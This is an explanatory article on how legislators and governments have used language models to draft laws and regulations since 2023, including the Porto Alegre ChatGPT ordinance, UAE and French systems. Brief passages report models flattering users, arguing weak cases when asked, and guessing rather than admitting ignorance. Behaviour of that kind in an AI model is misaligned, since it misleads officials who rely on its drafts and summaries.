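# Language models in the drafting of laws, regulations and official policy since 2023

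## How laws and regulations are written, and where a language model enters

A language model is a program that learns from large amounts of text and then continues or answers whatever a user gives it. Since 2023, legislators, ministries, agencies and courts have used language models to write or revise official texts. Some announced it, while others told nobody until the text had passed. In Porto Alegre, Brazil, for example, a councillor had ChatGPT write an ordinance and disclosed this only after it passed.

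Language models are used for tasks ranging from searching old statutes to drafting whole bills. One worry is that they make plain mistakes. A less visible one is that a law's effect depends on small choices of wording, and drafters who use a model's wording leave some of those choices to it. Whether such mistakes or choices reach the final text depends on who writes it at each stage and who checks it afterwards. The United States is a good example because public bodies there have described their procedures in detail and federal agencies have ambitious plans for language models.

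### From an instruction to a statute

The wording of a US statute comes fairly late in the drafting process. The House Office of the Legislative Counsel's *Introduction to Legislative Drafting* (2026) describes a drafter first identifying the problem and the end goal, then settling the specific means, and only then turning to the text. Writing the text raises many further questions, such as whether a policy for the States also covers the territories and the District of Columbia, whether a policy for individuals covers corporations, who gets an exception, which agency carries the policy out, whether a violation brings a criminal or a civil penalty, and when the law takes effect. A politician's instruction may answer few of these questions, and the bill has to settle the rest, either in its wording or by its silence.

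Legislators usually rely on legislative counsel, professional lawyers who turn their instructions into statutory text. Cross and Gluck (2023) credit these nonpartisan staff with drafting most federal legislation. Counsel take no side on policy. Ballou (2020), the head of the House office, told a subcommittee that their task is to express members' policies faithfully. No House rule requires members to use the office, according to the Congressional Research Service guide *Office of Legislative Counsel*, although committee guidelines call for its help with some floor amendments. A member can therefore bring in text from a lobby group, another legislature's statute book or a chatbot.

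After a member introduces a bill in the House, the Speaker refers it to a committee, which receives far more bills than it can pursue. The committee may hold a hearing, where agencies, industries and citizens' groups testify. It may then hold a markup, a meeting where members propose and vote on changes to the text and can replace all of it. If a majority of the committee votes for the bill, it goes to the full chamber. Many bills skip some of these steps, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to the Legislative Process in the U.S. Congress* (2025), and a bill can advance without a hearing.

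Most bills that reach the House floor go through a fast procedure that allows 40 minutes of debate and no floor amendments, and requires a two-thirds majority to pass. Ordinary members who want to change a definition in one of these bills have to do it before the bill reaches the floor, so a clause that nobody questions in committee may well reach the Senate unchanged. Senators have more freedom to amend, and forcing an end to debate usually takes 60 of the 100 senators. Both chambers must then agree to identical text, and the President has ten days, not counting Sundays, to sign or veto it.

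### From a statute to a regulation

Statutes often leave the details to an agency. Congress grants the authority, and the agency issues rules (also called regulations) that bind the public much as a statute does. The Administrative Procedure Act (APA) of 1946 sets the default procedure, known as notice and comment, and presidents since Ronald Reagan have added a White House review. The Congressional Research Service's *An Overview of Federal Regulations and the Rulemaking Process* (2026) describes the steps:

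1. The agency drafts a proposed rule with its justification and cites the statute that gives it the authority. The formal name is a Notice of Proposed Rulemaking (NPRM).
2. If the rule is significant, the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA) in the White House reviews it before publication. OIRA checks that it fits the President's policies, gathers the views of other agencies and, where the economic effects are large, examines the agency's analysis of costs and benefits.
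3. The agency publishes the proposal in the Federal Register, the government's official journal, and typically gives the public at least 30 days to comment.
4. Staff review the comments, prepare answers to the significant ones and may change the text. A significant final rule goes back to OIRA.
5. The agency publishes the final rule with a statement of its basis and purpose. It normally takes effect at least 30 days later.
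6. A person whom the rule harms can sue. A court may set the rule aside if the agency acted arbitrarily, exceeded its statutory authority, violated a constitutional right or broke the required procedure.

An agency that wants to repeal a regulation must publish a proposal, take comments and give reasons, as it did when it created the regulation, because the APA's definition of rulemaking includes repeal. *Some First Principles on Large Language Model Capabilities and Federal Rulemaking* (Ascher, 2026), an essay by a lawyer at the policy group Governing for Impact, gives the length and density of rulemaking documents as the obvious reason officials would want a program that writes.

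### What a direct final rule skips

The APA lets an agency skip the proposal when it finds "good cause", meaning that notice and comment would be impracticable, unnecessary or contrary to the public interest. One way to do this is to issue a direct final rule, which is meant for changes that the agency expects nobody to oppose. According to the Administrative Conference of the United States, a federal body that advises on procedure, the agency publishes the final text and asks for comments at the same time, and the rule takes effect only if no significant adverse comment arrives. If one does, the agency withdraws the rule and can start again with an ordinary proposal.

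When an agency issues a rule without a proposal, people don't get a published draft to argue with before the agency has committed itself, or written answers from the agency. Such rules are also exempt from the procedural requirements of the Regulatory Flexibility Act and of part of the Unfunded Mandates Reform Act, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Good Cause Exception to Notice and Comment Rulemaking* (2025). OIRA can still review a significant rule, but otherwise the safeguard depends on an outsider reading the text in time and objecting.

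Two related kinds of rule give the public even less chance to comment. An interim final rule takes effect on publication, and the agency collects comments afterwards. A plain final rule can take effect with no comment period.

Agencies were issuing some rules without first proposing them well before 2023. *Federal Rulemaking* (2026), a study by the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, counted 1,177 major rules between January 2013 and January 2025 and examined 128 that agencies had issued without a proposal. Only 12 of the 128 were direct final rules, and the agencies reported no adverse comments on them. Direct final rules are far more common for small matters. The Congressional Research Service cites an estimate of 100 to 300 a year between 1995 and 2016.

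In April 2025 President Trump directed agency heads to invoke the good cause exception to notice and comment when they repeal regulations they consider unlawful. Hart-Curran and Kranz (2026) argue in *Evading Notice and Comment in the Second Trump Administration* that the administration is stretching the exceptions, citing a count that about 31 percent of final rules in its first six months skipped notice and comment. That share is not unusual, since Congress's auditors found that 35 percent of major rules and 44 percent of other rules were issued without a proposal from 2003 to 2010, though the counts may not cover quite the same rules. The argument is stronger about the kind of rule issued without comment. In December 2025 the Justice Department removed liability for discriminatory effects from its regulations under Title VI of the Civil Rights Act, and took no comments before or after.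 Agencies had historically issued rules this way only when Congress or a court had left them no choice.

### How a language model produces text

Developers first train a language model to predict the next word in a huge collection of writing. Further training makes it better at following instructions. To answer a question, the model assigns a probability to each word or word fragment that might come next, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats. The choice is partly random, so the same question can produce different answers.

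The prompt is the instructions and material the model receives. A tool's builder can set part of it, called the system prompt, which goes to the model with every request and which users may never see. An agency could use a system prompt to set the format of its documents, or to tell the model to favour repeal wherever the statute allows it.

Training of this kind yields good grammar more reliably than true statements. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) explains that spelling mistakes disappear as models grow because spelling follows regular patterns, but a model can only guess a stranger's birthday, which follows none. When the company's researchers asked a widely used chatbot for the title of one co-author's dissertation, it gave three different titles, all wrong. Tests that count only correct answers add to the problem by rewarding guessing over admitting ignorance. On one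 set of factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini declined to answer 1 percent of the time and was wrong 75 percent of the time. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini declined 52 percent of the time and was wrong 26 percent of the time, with nearly the same share of right answers. Both models date from 2025, but *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) reports that the problem persists in state-of-the-art systems.

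Legal drafting combines highly regular phrasing with arbitrary facts such as section numbers, case names and dates. A model can therefore write a clause that looks professional but relies on a source that does not exist or does not support the claim. Giving the model the relevant sources probably helps prevent this.

Ascher also points out that models tend to tell users what they want to hear and will probably argue a weak case if asked. This weakness matters particularly for the reasons an agency gives. Polished prose may lead the reader to accept a weak case without enough checking, a tendency psychologists call automation bias.

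### Five degrees of involvement

The phrase "an AI wrote the law" can describe very different things. A model's part in an official text may be any of these:

1. Finding material. A drafter asks for every existing provision that a new bill might contradict.
2. Summarising. A tool condenses several thousand public comments into a list of arguments for and against a proposed rule.
3. Writing text to human instructions. A legislator fixes who must register, by when and with what fine, and the model writes the clause.
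4. Proposing what the rule should be. A ministry asks what a law on electric scooters ought to contain, and the model suggests the age limit and the exemptions.
5. Deciding. A tool marks a regulation for repeal, and the agency repeals it on the strength of the mark alone.

In the last case, "deciding" means that the person with the authority still votes or signs but exercises no judgement of their own.

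A model asked to draft a law to instructions can easily end up proposing policy too. For example, a councillor who asks for an ordinance against noisy bars may get back eight clauses in which the model has chosen the closing hour, the fine and the exempt districts. One way to check for this is to find out who answered each of the drafting questions that House counsel asks, which cover scope, exceptions, enforcement and timing.

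Giving a language model a smaller part in the process does not always reduce the risk. An agency must respond to significant comments, and if it misses one because a model's summary left it out, a court may strike the rule down. Ascher is unsure whether staff can verify such a summary without reviewing the comments. If they can't, the tool saves them little work.

### Embedded objectives, declared purposes and errors

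An embedded objective is an aim that a legal text serves in effect, through its definitions, defaults, thresholds, exemptions and omissions, whether or not anyone states it. For example, a bill might open by promising help for small farms but grant a fixed sum per hectare with no ceiling. The largest payments would then go to whoever farms the most land, so support for large farms would be an embedded objective of the bill. To find such an objective, a reader sets the preamble aside and works out who gains and who loses when officials apply the text as written.

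A single word can change what a law does. In House drafting practice, a definition that uses "means" is a closed list and one that uses "includes" is open, so swapping the two words changes whom the law covers. Replacing "shall" with "may" turns an agency's duty into an option.

The declared purpose is the aim the drafters state in a purpose clause, a preamble or the explanation that accompanies a rule. It can match the embedded objective or differ from it, as in the farm bill. The House Office of the Legislative Counsel discourages purpose clauses that only summarise a bill, partly because readers may interpret any difference between the clause and the operative text in ways that are hard to predict.

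An error is a mistake that can be checked against a fact or an instruction, such as a reference to a repealed section or a fine of 10,000 where the minister said 1,000. The farm bill contains no error unless the instructions called for a ceiling. A single error may happen to favour somebody, but over many drafts unrelated errors should favour different people, while an aim shifts the drafts in the same direction each time.

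Officials can put an aim into a draft themselves, through their request or through the system prompt of their agency's tool. If they have the system prompt favour repeal, drafts that favour repeal are following their instructions. The public and the staff who use the tool may not know this, but it is still a policy choice by people whom a legislature or a court can hold to account. If a private supplier writes the system prompt, the aim still comes from people, but they are much less accountable.

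An aim comes from the model when nobody asked for it and the model's training leads it to fill gaps in a consistent direction. This doesn't require the model to want anything. Ascher notes that past writing about a policy problem may shape what a model produces. A model trained mostly on one side's bills might reproduce that side's exemptions. In principle, one can test for the source by removing the suspect instruction and running the same request many times. If the slant disappears, it came from the instruction, and if it stays, it more likely came from the model. Outsiders can seldom run this test because they usually lack the prompt. An official who notices the model's choice and keeps it becomes responsible for it, but the aim still came from the model.

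### What counts as a documented case

A case counts as documented if it rests on an admission by someone who used the model or commissioned the text, on an official record such as a contract, a court order or an agency's inventory of its AI tools, or on press reporting based on documents. Suspicious phrasing is not enough, since people write stock phrases too. The evidence must also support the specific claim. For example, an inventory entry can prove that a tool exists without showing whether anyone used it to write a rule, and a legislator's admission can establish the use of ChatGPT without showing how many of its sentences remained after the committee's changes.

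Announced plans are even weaker evidence about the law. Ascher mentions a 2025 proposal by DOGE, the Trump administration's cost-cutting office, to use a language model to rescind half of all federal regulations, and a reported plan at the Department of Transportation to have Google's Gemini write proposed rules. Such announcements don't change anyone's legal obligations, and even a published proposal doesn't until the agency issues a final rule. Agencies publish direct final rules as final text, but these have no force until the comment period has passed without a significant objection and the effective date has arrived.

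## Bills and ordinances that legislators wrote with chatbots

In 2023 and 2024, legislators in Brazil, the United States and Costa Rica used OpenAI's ChatGPT to write all or part of a bill, resolution or ordinance. The ordinance from Porto Alegre, Brazil, is the most useful case because the request, the model's draft and the final law are all public, so anyone can compare them to see which parts of the law came from the model.

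### One sentence about water meters

Ramiro Rosário, a councillor in Porto Alegre, wanted to stop the city's water department, DMAE, from charging property owners to replace stolen water meters. In June 2023 he described the bill to ChatGPT in one sentence, which named the city and the department, stated the ban, and specified that the bill should originate in the council and not the executive. He did not mention deadlines, exceptions or penalties.

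News reports give different lengths for this one-sentence prompt. The Associated Press report *Brazilian city enacts an ordinance secretly written by a surprising new staffer* (Jeantet and Savarese, 2023) gives 49 words, Global Voices' *A Brazilian municipality has approved a bill written by ChatGPT* gives 289 characters, and Scottish Legal News' *Brazil* gives around 250. The full prompt, in a document on the website of the city council, the Câmara Municipal de Porto Alegre, has 49 words in Portuguese and 287 characters with spaces, or 239 without. The word count is therefore right, 289 is two characters too high, and 250 is a loose rounding.

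ChatGPT, then running on the GPT-3.5 model, wrote a title, eight articles and a justification. The table compares the articles with the request and with the law the mayor signed.

| ChatGPT's article | Did Rosário ask for it? | What happened to it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. DMAE may not charge the owner for replacing a stolen meter | Yes | Kept, but for the "user of the service" instead of the owner |
| 2. DMAE replaces the meter and pays for it | By implication | Kept, with maintenance of the new meter added |
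| 3. The owner must report the theft immediately and give the details | No | Kept |
| 4. DMAE must replace the meter within 30 days of the report | No | Kept |
| 5. If DMAE misses the deadline, the owner pays no water bills for the time without a meter | No | Kept, reworded |
| 6. DMAE may charge for the new meter if the owner's proven negligence led to the theft | No | Kept, reworded |
| 7. DMAE may issue further rules to apply the law | No | Deleted |
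| 8. The law takes effect on publication | No, but routine | Kept |

Five of the eight articles (3 to 7) contain policy that Rosário had not requested, and four of those five became law.

The 30-day deadline and the waiver of water bills have attracted the most attention, and they could cost the city money. As the law is worded, if DMAE replaces a meter on day 31, the customer seems to owe nothing for the whole period without a meter, not just for the one day of delay. The clause costs DMAE nothing if it normally replaces meters within a week, but many customers get free water if it normally takes two months.

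The negligence exception may matter more, because it narrows the ban itself. Rosário asked for a law under which people would not pay for stolen meters, but the exception means some of them still do. The law doesn't define adequate security for a meter, so DMAE and eventually the courts will have to decide. If they expect a locked cage around every meter, the exception could remove much of the ban's protection.

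The model's additions are policy choices rather than errors, and they don't all favour one side. The deadline and the waiver help customers, while the duty to report and the negligence exception help DMAE. A single draft would not be enough to show a consistent slant anyway.

### What the council's drafters changed

Rosário told the Associated Press that he presented ChatGPT's text unchanged. His office did copy all of it into the council's electronic files on 7 June 2023, but the justification stopped mid-sentence because ChatGPT had reached its length limit. The council's legislative drafting section pointed out that the text was incomplete, and on 21 June the office sent a new justification, also from ChatGPT.

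Two days later the drafting section reported that it had corrected the spelling and adapted the draft to better legislative technique. The comparison on the council's website shows larger changes. The drafters turned a free-standing law into a new article of a 1987 law on water and sewage services. They deleted the power to issue further rules and made DMAE responsible for maintaining the new meter as well as installing it. They also replaced the property owner with the user of the service, which could matter to a tenant who pays the water bill.

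Rosário's claim is therefore true of his own office but not of the text that the council voted on. Human drafters also made some choices that nobody had requested, which they treated as matters of technique. But a councillor could have asked the drafting section why it had replaced "owner" with "user", whereas any explanation the model generated afterwards would not necessarily have identified the cause of the original wording.

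The drafters paid less attention to the justification. In the bill as filed, *Projeto de Lei Complementar* (Rosário, 2023), the justification still refers to property owners in several places, although the article now protects users. It also states that DMAE is responsible for the security of the meters. In the Câmara Municipal de Porto Alegre's *Parecer Prévio nº 713/23* (2023), an advisory opinion dated 20 July, the council's legal office noted that the user normally bears this responsibility, having a duty to look after the equipment, and cited three court decisions. The justification may have meant only that DMAE ought to be responsible. As a description of the law at the time, the claim was probably wrong, and it was the bill's main reason for calling the existing charges unfair.

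### Whether anyone debated the additions

The legal office concluded that a law could move this responsibility from the user to the city. It did not discuss the deadline, the waiver or the negligence exception in its opinion, and it left the councillors to judge the merits of the bill.

The bill then went to the Committee on Constitution and Justice. According to the Câmara Municipal de Porto Alegre's *Parecer CCJ* (2023), the committee approved its rapporteur's opinion by seven votes to none on 22 August. Rosário, the committee's vice-president, voted in favour. The rapporteur considered whether the city may legislate on water services and whether a councillor, and not just the mayor, may propose such a law, and she found no legal obstacle. She did not mention the 30-day deadline, even though it imposes a new duty on a department that the mayor runs.

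Both opinions describe the bill using its official summary, which mentions only the ban Rosário asked for, on charging users for stolen meters. The summary omits what ChatGPT added.

The Brasilians' *Porto Alegre Passes Law 100% Written by ChatGPT* reports that several committees examined the bill. The additions may have been discussed in committee or on the floor, but the Câmara Municipal de Porto Alegre's *Redação Final* (2023), the final wording that five councillors signed in late October, contains the same clauses as the bill filed in June. The 36-member council approved the bill unanimously in October. Mayor Sebastião Melo signed it on 23 November as the Prefeitura Municipal de Porto Alegre's *Lei Complementar nº 993* (2023), and it took effect on publication.

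The justification that ChatGPT generated, which accompanied the bill, covered the deadline, the waiver and the negligence exception. Any councillor who read it knew about three of the four additions that survived, but Rosário concealed who had written them.

Rosário had noticed at least one of them himself. In a Wall Street Journal report republished by the Greek newspaper To Vima, he said that the waiver, which came from the model, had never occurred to him and that he had no idea where the 30 days came from. He told another outlet, in an interview quoted by Global Voices, that he thought the waiver was a good idea and kept it "even though it wasn't mine".

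It's less clear that anyone checked whether 30 days was a sensible figure. Rosário said he asked DMAE for help with the bill and never got a reply. Without ChatGPT, according to the same Wall Street Journal report, one of his assistants would have had to work out how DMAE operates. That work might have revealed how long a replacement usually takes. Someone on his staff would also have had to check whether the bill was constitutional, which the council's legal office and the committee did instead. ChatGPT wrote the draft in 15 seconds, but some of the work it saved Rosário's team was left to other public employees, and some was apparently never done.

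Rosário defended the method by arguing that councillors often copy a similar law from another city, and that ChatGPT does much the same with laws already on the internet. Many local laws do come about by copying, but a councillor who copies a law from another city knows its source, unlike one who uses ChatGPT. If a 30-day deadline came from another city, for example, the councillor could phone that city's water department and ask how often it misses the deadline.

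### The announcement and the reaction

Rosário announced on social media on 29 November, six days after the law took effect, that ChatGPT had written it. He told the Associated Press that he had kept this quiet on purpose because, if he had disclosed it earlier, the proposal "certainly wouldn't even have been taken to a vote". He thought it would be unfair for residents to lose a useful law just because ChatGPT had drafted it, and he also wanted to start a debate about AI in government. The Wall Street Journal reported that he had picked a boring subject because he expected such a proposal to pass easily.

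The council's president, Hamilton Sossmeier, first called the law a "dangerous precedent" and worried that more complex laws might follow. He soon changed his mind, saying he had read more about the subject and that this was going to be a trend. Other councillors told Rosário that he had behaved unethically. One of them, João Bosco Vaz, said Rosário should have talked to his colleagues first and called for the law to be revoked.

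Rosário is right that a good clause doesn't become a bad one because a chatbot wrote it, but his argument depends on the councillors judging the clauses the same way whoever wrote them. They may have assumed, as they reasonably could with a colleague's bill, that someone in his office had looked into the replacement times, and so had good reason not to ask. Knowing that the figure came from a chatbot would have given them a reason to ask, though it might also have led them to reject the bill without reading it, as Rosário feared.

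### Four cases with less secrecy

In January 2023, before the Porto Alegre case, Barry Finegold, a Democratic state senator in Massachusetts, filed a bill to regulate AI models such as ChatGPT. He said openly that he had drafted it with ChatGPT's help, and roughly estimated that the chatbot "got us 70 percent of what we needed". Jeantet and Savarese reported that the bill had not come to a vote by the end of November 2023.

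Finegold favours using ChatGPT to draft bills as long as everyone knows about it, and he wants a watermark on the text it generates. He thinks it can help with tedious work, such as finding and citing existing laws correctly. A chatbot may invent some citations, but a colleague can look those up. If it adds an exception that nobody requested, the error is harder to catch because there is no source to check it against.

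Also in January 2023, Ted Lieu, a Democratic member of the US House of Representatives, introduced a resolution whose entire text ChatGPT had written. He had asked it for a resolution in his name saying that Congress should focus on AI, and he disclosed this when he introduced the text. Lieu left almost all of the content to ChatGPT, but the content could do little harm because a resolution of this kind only expresses an opinion and is not binding, even if the House adopts it.

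DailyAI reported that Costa Rican lawmakers used ChatGPT in 2023 to draft a bill to regulate AI. The bill's sponsors openly acknowledged ChatGPT's role. A request for a whole regulatory law can leave far more to the model than Rosário's request did, including the law's scope and penalties. Legislators can still rewrite every clause of a filed bill before a vote.

In Arizona, a much smaller piece of ChatGPT's text became law. Alexander Kolodin, a Republican state representative, used ChatGPT for the definition of a deepfake in a 2024 law he sponsored. The law deals with convincing fake images, video or audio of real people, mainly election candidates. Kolodin spoke publicly about using ChatGPT after the governor had signed the bill.

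Kolodin's case is a good reason not to judge a model's influence on a law by how much of the text it wrote. The definition is a small part of the text, but it determines which recordings the law covers. If it covers only wholly synthetic video, for example, the law does not apply to a real speech with one altered sentence. Lieu's resolution, which ChatGPT wrote in full, has no such legal effect on anyone.

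| Case | The model's part | When the legislator disclosed it | Legal effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| US House, Lieu, 2023 | Wrote the whole resolution from a general request, including its content | On introduction | None, even if adopted |
| Massachusetts, Finegold, 2023 | Wrote much of a draft that people completed | On filing | None while it remained a bill |
| Costa Rica, 2023 | Drafted a bill and proposed much of its content | On filing | None while it remained a bill |
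| Porto Alegre, Rosário, 2023 | Wrote the ban to instructions and proposed five further provisions | Six days after the law took effect | Binding, with four of those provisions |
| Arizona, Kolodin, 2024 | Wrote one definition | Publicly, after signature | Binding, as part of a longer law |

The public learned of ChatGPT's part in the two binding laws only after their text was final. Five cases are far too few to show that disclosure harms a bill's chances. Most bills fail anyway, and the three whose sponsors disclosed ChatGPT's role early were meant either to be symbolic or to regulate a new industry, which is harder to do than passing a water meter rule.

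### Why admitted cases are a poor guide to the rest

These cases are public because the legislators chose to talk about them, and most had a reason to. Four of the five texts concern AI, so using a chatbot helped make the sponsor's point or at least gave reporters a story. Rosário wanted to show what the technology could do. A legislator who asks a chatbot for three clauses of a property tax bill has no similar reason to mention it and may expect colleagues to object.

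The cases therefore can't show how common the practice is, or whether legislators who don't disclose it are more or less careful than those who do. Some probably rewrite every line of a chatbot's draft and so may have little to disclose. Others may file the draft unchanged, as Rosário's office did. Most known examples also come from people who were experimenting in public and could expect reporters to examine the result, unlike someone who uses a chatbot merely to save time.

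The Porto Alegre case shows that such use can go unnoticed. Rosário's office filed the draft 175 days before he announced its origin. In that time, the drafting section received a justification that broke off mid-sentence, the legal office and a committee wrote opinions on the bill, and the whole council voted for it. Sossmeier learned about ChatGPT's role from a post that Rosário chose to write.

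## Drafting systems built for governments and parliaments

Some governments are building systems specifically for the people who make laws, whereas Rosário and the other legislators used a public chatbot on their own initiative. The United Arab Emirates (UAE) has the most ambitious plan, for a system that would find faults in the country's laws and propose amendments, but the system was still in development in November 2026. The French finance ministry has built, and published test results for, a model that summarises parliamentary amendments. The UK government has a tool that searches parliamentary debates and helps officials guess how members will react to a policy.

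### The Emirati plan

On 14 April 2025 the UAE Cabinet approved a Regulatory Intelligence Office within its General Secretariat. According to Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid chairs UAE Cabinet meeting*, the office will bring all federal and local laws into one database and use AI to connect them to court rulings, government procedures and public services. Officials call this a smart legislative map. Someone amending a rule on trade licences could use the map to quickly find the judgments that interpret the rule and the offices that apply it.

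The government wants the map to support a continuous loop:

1. The system gathers data on how existing laws affect people and the economy, and follows new laws abroad.
2. It looks for gaps, overlaps and contradictions in Emirati law.
3. It proposes amendments, including draft text.
4. Specialists review the drafts, and human legislators approve and issue the law.
5. The system measures the effects of the new law, which may lead it to propose further amendments.

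While Rosário brought his own problem to ChatGPT, the Emirati design also lets the system select problems to address. The system can therefore influence policy before anyone has written an instruction, and officials may never look at the problems it doesn't flag.

The General Secretariat described two more features to officials in May 2025, according to UAE Legislation's *The General Secretariat of the Cabinet introduces its New Regulatory Intelligence Ecosystem* (2025). The system would simulate a law's effects before legislators issue it, and would connect directly to government databases to make compliance automatic. Automatic compliance could make drafting errors more harmful. An official applying a clause by hand may notice that an income limit is missing a zero, but a database would apply the wrong limit to everyone at once.

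### The claim of 70 percent

In its announcement, the Cabinet promised that the system would speed up lawmaking by up to 70 percent by reducing the time needed for research, drafting, evaluation and enactment. At the May briefing, officials spoke of shortening the process from months to weeks. Both figures are forecasts. The announcement does not state how long an Emirati law takes now, and almost any improvement would count as "up to" 70 percent.

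There is also good reason to doubt that faster drafting could save so much time. The security expert Bruce Schneier and the data scientist Nathan Sanders argue in *AI-Generated Law Isn’t Necessarily a Terrible Idea*, published on Schneier on Security, that drafting is rarely what holds up a law. Bargaining over its content takes much longer, even when only a small ruling elite takes part. Suppose a law takes ten months, three of them for research and drafting. If a model did that work instantly, the government would save 30 percent of the time. To save 70 percent, it would also have to cut four of the seven months spent evaluating and agreeing on the law, which is when people find many of a draft's mistakes.

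### The white paper

In January 2026 the government presented a white paper on the system at the World Economic Forum in Davos. According to UAE Legislation's *UAE Government launches at World Economic Forum in Davos its 1st Whitepaper* (2026), the General Secretariat produced it with the consultancy PwC and Presight, a company in the Emirati AI group G42. The white paper expands the map into a "Unified Regulatory Digital Twin", a live digital copy of the country's laws and how they operate, which would also propose amendments.

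Under the white paper's rule for human control, called Sovereign Governance-in-the-Loop, AI assists legislators and a human makes the decision at every critical point. How much control this gives people depends on which points count as critical. The model has little room to set policy unnoticed if an official separately approves the choice of problem, the proposed solution and the wording, but it may already have determined the exceptions and thresholds if the official approves only the finished draft.

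*UAE explores AI-assisted law making and 'dynamic' regulatory regime*, an account of the white paper by the law firm Pinsent Masons, lists its other principles, including transparency and accessibility, continuous improvement, and secure and ethical use. Another principle puts "legislative coherence and clarity" ahead of "faster law". This is in some tension with the 70 percent target, but a tool that finds contradictions between old laws could make a new one both quicker to write and clearer.

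Marie Chowdhry, a lawyer at the firm, expects the rules for businesses to change more often. This may be a serious drawback even if every amendment is an improvement. For example, a restaurant owner who builds a kitchen to meet the current fire code gains little from a slightly better code six months later.

The system would also evaluate new laws against metrics that people define, and the choice of metric can easily embed an objective. For example, if officials measure a labour law by the number of new companies, the system will tend to give lower ratings to clauses that protect workers at some cost to employers. That preference would come from the officials who chose the metric, though they might not have thought they were choosing between workers and employers.

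### What the UAE has built so far

At Davos, Maryam Al Hammadi, the Cabinet's secretary-general, also announced that the UAE had updated 90 percent of its federal legislation. UAE Cabinet's *Maryam Al Hammadi* (2026) presents the update as an earlier achievement that prepared the way for the new AI system, which the government was "currently developing". The update took four years, according to Arab News' *UAE outlines approach to AI governance amid regulation debate*, so most of it was done before the office existed.

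The UAE government put a related system, the Cabinet AI Advisor, into use on 2 September 2026. It consists of 32 AI assistants that analyse policies and legislation, assess their likely effects and give ministers recommendations, according to Khaleej Times' *UAE launches 32 AI Cabinet advisers to support government decision-making* (2026). The National's *Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid announces AI curriculum for all schools in UAE* (2026) adds that the system takes national priorities into account and connects each new topic to past Cabinet decisions. The published descriptions cover advice, not drafting, though a recommendation to reject a draft law may affect policy more than a clause written by a model.

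The drafting system is less advanced. In November 2026, Al Hammadi told an audience in Dubai that the government was working on it and hoped to open it to government bodies, legislators and legal specialists in 2027, according to Al Bayan's *مريم الحمادي* (2026). *Maryam Al Hammadi sets out three pillars for legislating the unknown* (2026), from the state news agency WAM, still describes the 70 percent figure as an aim.

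In these statements, the government does not name any law that the system drafted, so there is no documented case of the system drafting an Emirati law now in force. Emirati officials, like officials anywhere, may use ordinary chatbots for drafting.

### LLaMandement, a model for French amendments

French members of parliament can propose thousands of amendments to a single bill, and the government has to take a position on each one. Civil servants send every amendment to the right office, check whether parliament has seen something similar before, and write a memorandum for the minister to use during the debate. The memorandum gives a short factual summary of the amendment, followed by the government's position and arguments.

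The finance ministry's tax directorate, the Direction générale des Finances publiques, led a project to automate part of this work. *LLaMandement* (Gesnouin, Tannier and colleagues, 2024) describes tools for all three tasks, but only the summaries need a language model. A simpler program assigns amendments to offices by looking for key terms. On the 2024 finance bill, it automatically assigned 94 percent of about 5,400 amendments in under ten minutes, though not necessarily all to the correct office. Another program, which compares the wording of amendments, found earlier counterparts for about a sixth of them.

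To build the summarising model, the team started from LLaMA, Meta's family of general models. They trained it further on 15,397 amendments to bills from 2023, each paired with a summary written by a civil servant. The bills covered defence, green industry, public finances and several other subjects. The team used a training method that needs little computing power and adjusted the equivalent of only 0.4 percent of the model's internal numbers, or parameters. They published the model and the training data.

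The model receives the text of an amendment, about two pages on average, and returns a short neutral summary. Human drafters typically write summaries such as "Abolish the real estate wealth tax", or a sentence saying that the amendment raises a land tax exemption to 50 percent.

Ten experienced tax drafters then rated summaries of 30 amendments that the model had not seen in training, without knowing who or what had written each summary. The team converted their ratings to a scale of 0 to 20. In the table, the number after each model's name is its size in billions of parameters, and a higher standard deviation means the ratings varied more.

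| Author of the summaries | Average score | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Human drafters | 16.5 | 5.2 |
| LLaMA 70B with sample summaries in the prompt | 15.5 | 6.4 |
| LLaMandement 13B | 15.1 | 6.8 |
| LLaMandement 7B | 14.1 | 6.4 |
| LLaMA 70B without samples | 13.9 | 5.4 |
| mT5, an older model | 4.9 | 5.7 |
| T5, an older model | 1.0 | 3.4 |

Gesnouin and colleagues claim that the model matches "the robustness of a specialized legal drafter". That slightly overstates the result, since the model's average rating was 1.4 points lower and its ratings varied more. With only 30 amendments, though, the gap could be due to chance. The extra training mainly made a small model about as good as one five times its size, and the small model is cheaper to run.

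An average rating also doesn't show how often a summary is seriously wrong, which is what a minister most needs to know. A single summary that overlooks a tax rise could lead the government to support the wrong amendment, while thirty slightly clumsy ones do little harm. The test would have been more useful if the drafters had also counted factual errors and important omissions.

The team's tests for political bias are even less informative. They gave the model the beginnings of English sentences about political ideologies and measured how often it continued them with hurtful language. It did so for 0.59 percent of right-wing prompts and 0.21 percent of left-wing ones. But a model that rarely produces hurtful language could still summarise one party's amendments less accurately than another's. Drafters could test for this by comparing its summaries of similar amendments from rival parties.

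### How a summary or a routing decision can change policy

LLaMandement doesn't write any law, but ministers and officials may rely on its summaries when they decide which amendments to support. The team's sample amendment shows how a summary could mislead them. Its operative text raises three limits on the tax-free amounts employers may pay towards greener commuting, and adds a tobacco tax to replace the lost revenue. The explanatory note also suggests that the state could pay half of the total, but the operative text doesn't provide for this. A summary that relied on the note would wrongly report a state contribution, and a minister might oppose the amendment because of that cost.

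People leave important things out of summaries too, as in the official summary of Porto Alegre's water meter bill. But a model that summarises every amendment could make the same kind of omission thousands of times. If it regularly left out exemptions, for example, ministers would think amendments were stricter than they are.

Which office the program sends an amendment to can matter just as much, because each office looks for different things. For example, when an amendment cuts the tax on diesel for farmers, the tax office will probably calculate the lost revenue, while the environment ministry will look at emissions. If the program sends it only to the tax office, the minister may never hear the environmental argument.

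Searching for similar amendments is also risky because these programs compare only wording. If a member resubmits last year's amendment with "may" in place of "shall", the program will find a near-perfect match, and a hurried official might reuse last year's answer.

### Predicting parliament's reaction

The UK government's Parlex helps officials with an earlier stage of the process. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology describes it as a search tool using a language model to summarise results from parliamentary records. Ministers' private offices use it to prepare briefings and get ready for debates, and policy teams use it to find the main themes of past debates and quotations from members. The teams that take bills through parliament use it too. A related tool, Lex, searches about 1.5 million sections of legislation and 63,000 court cases, which could help a drafter find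 existing provisions a new clause would affect.

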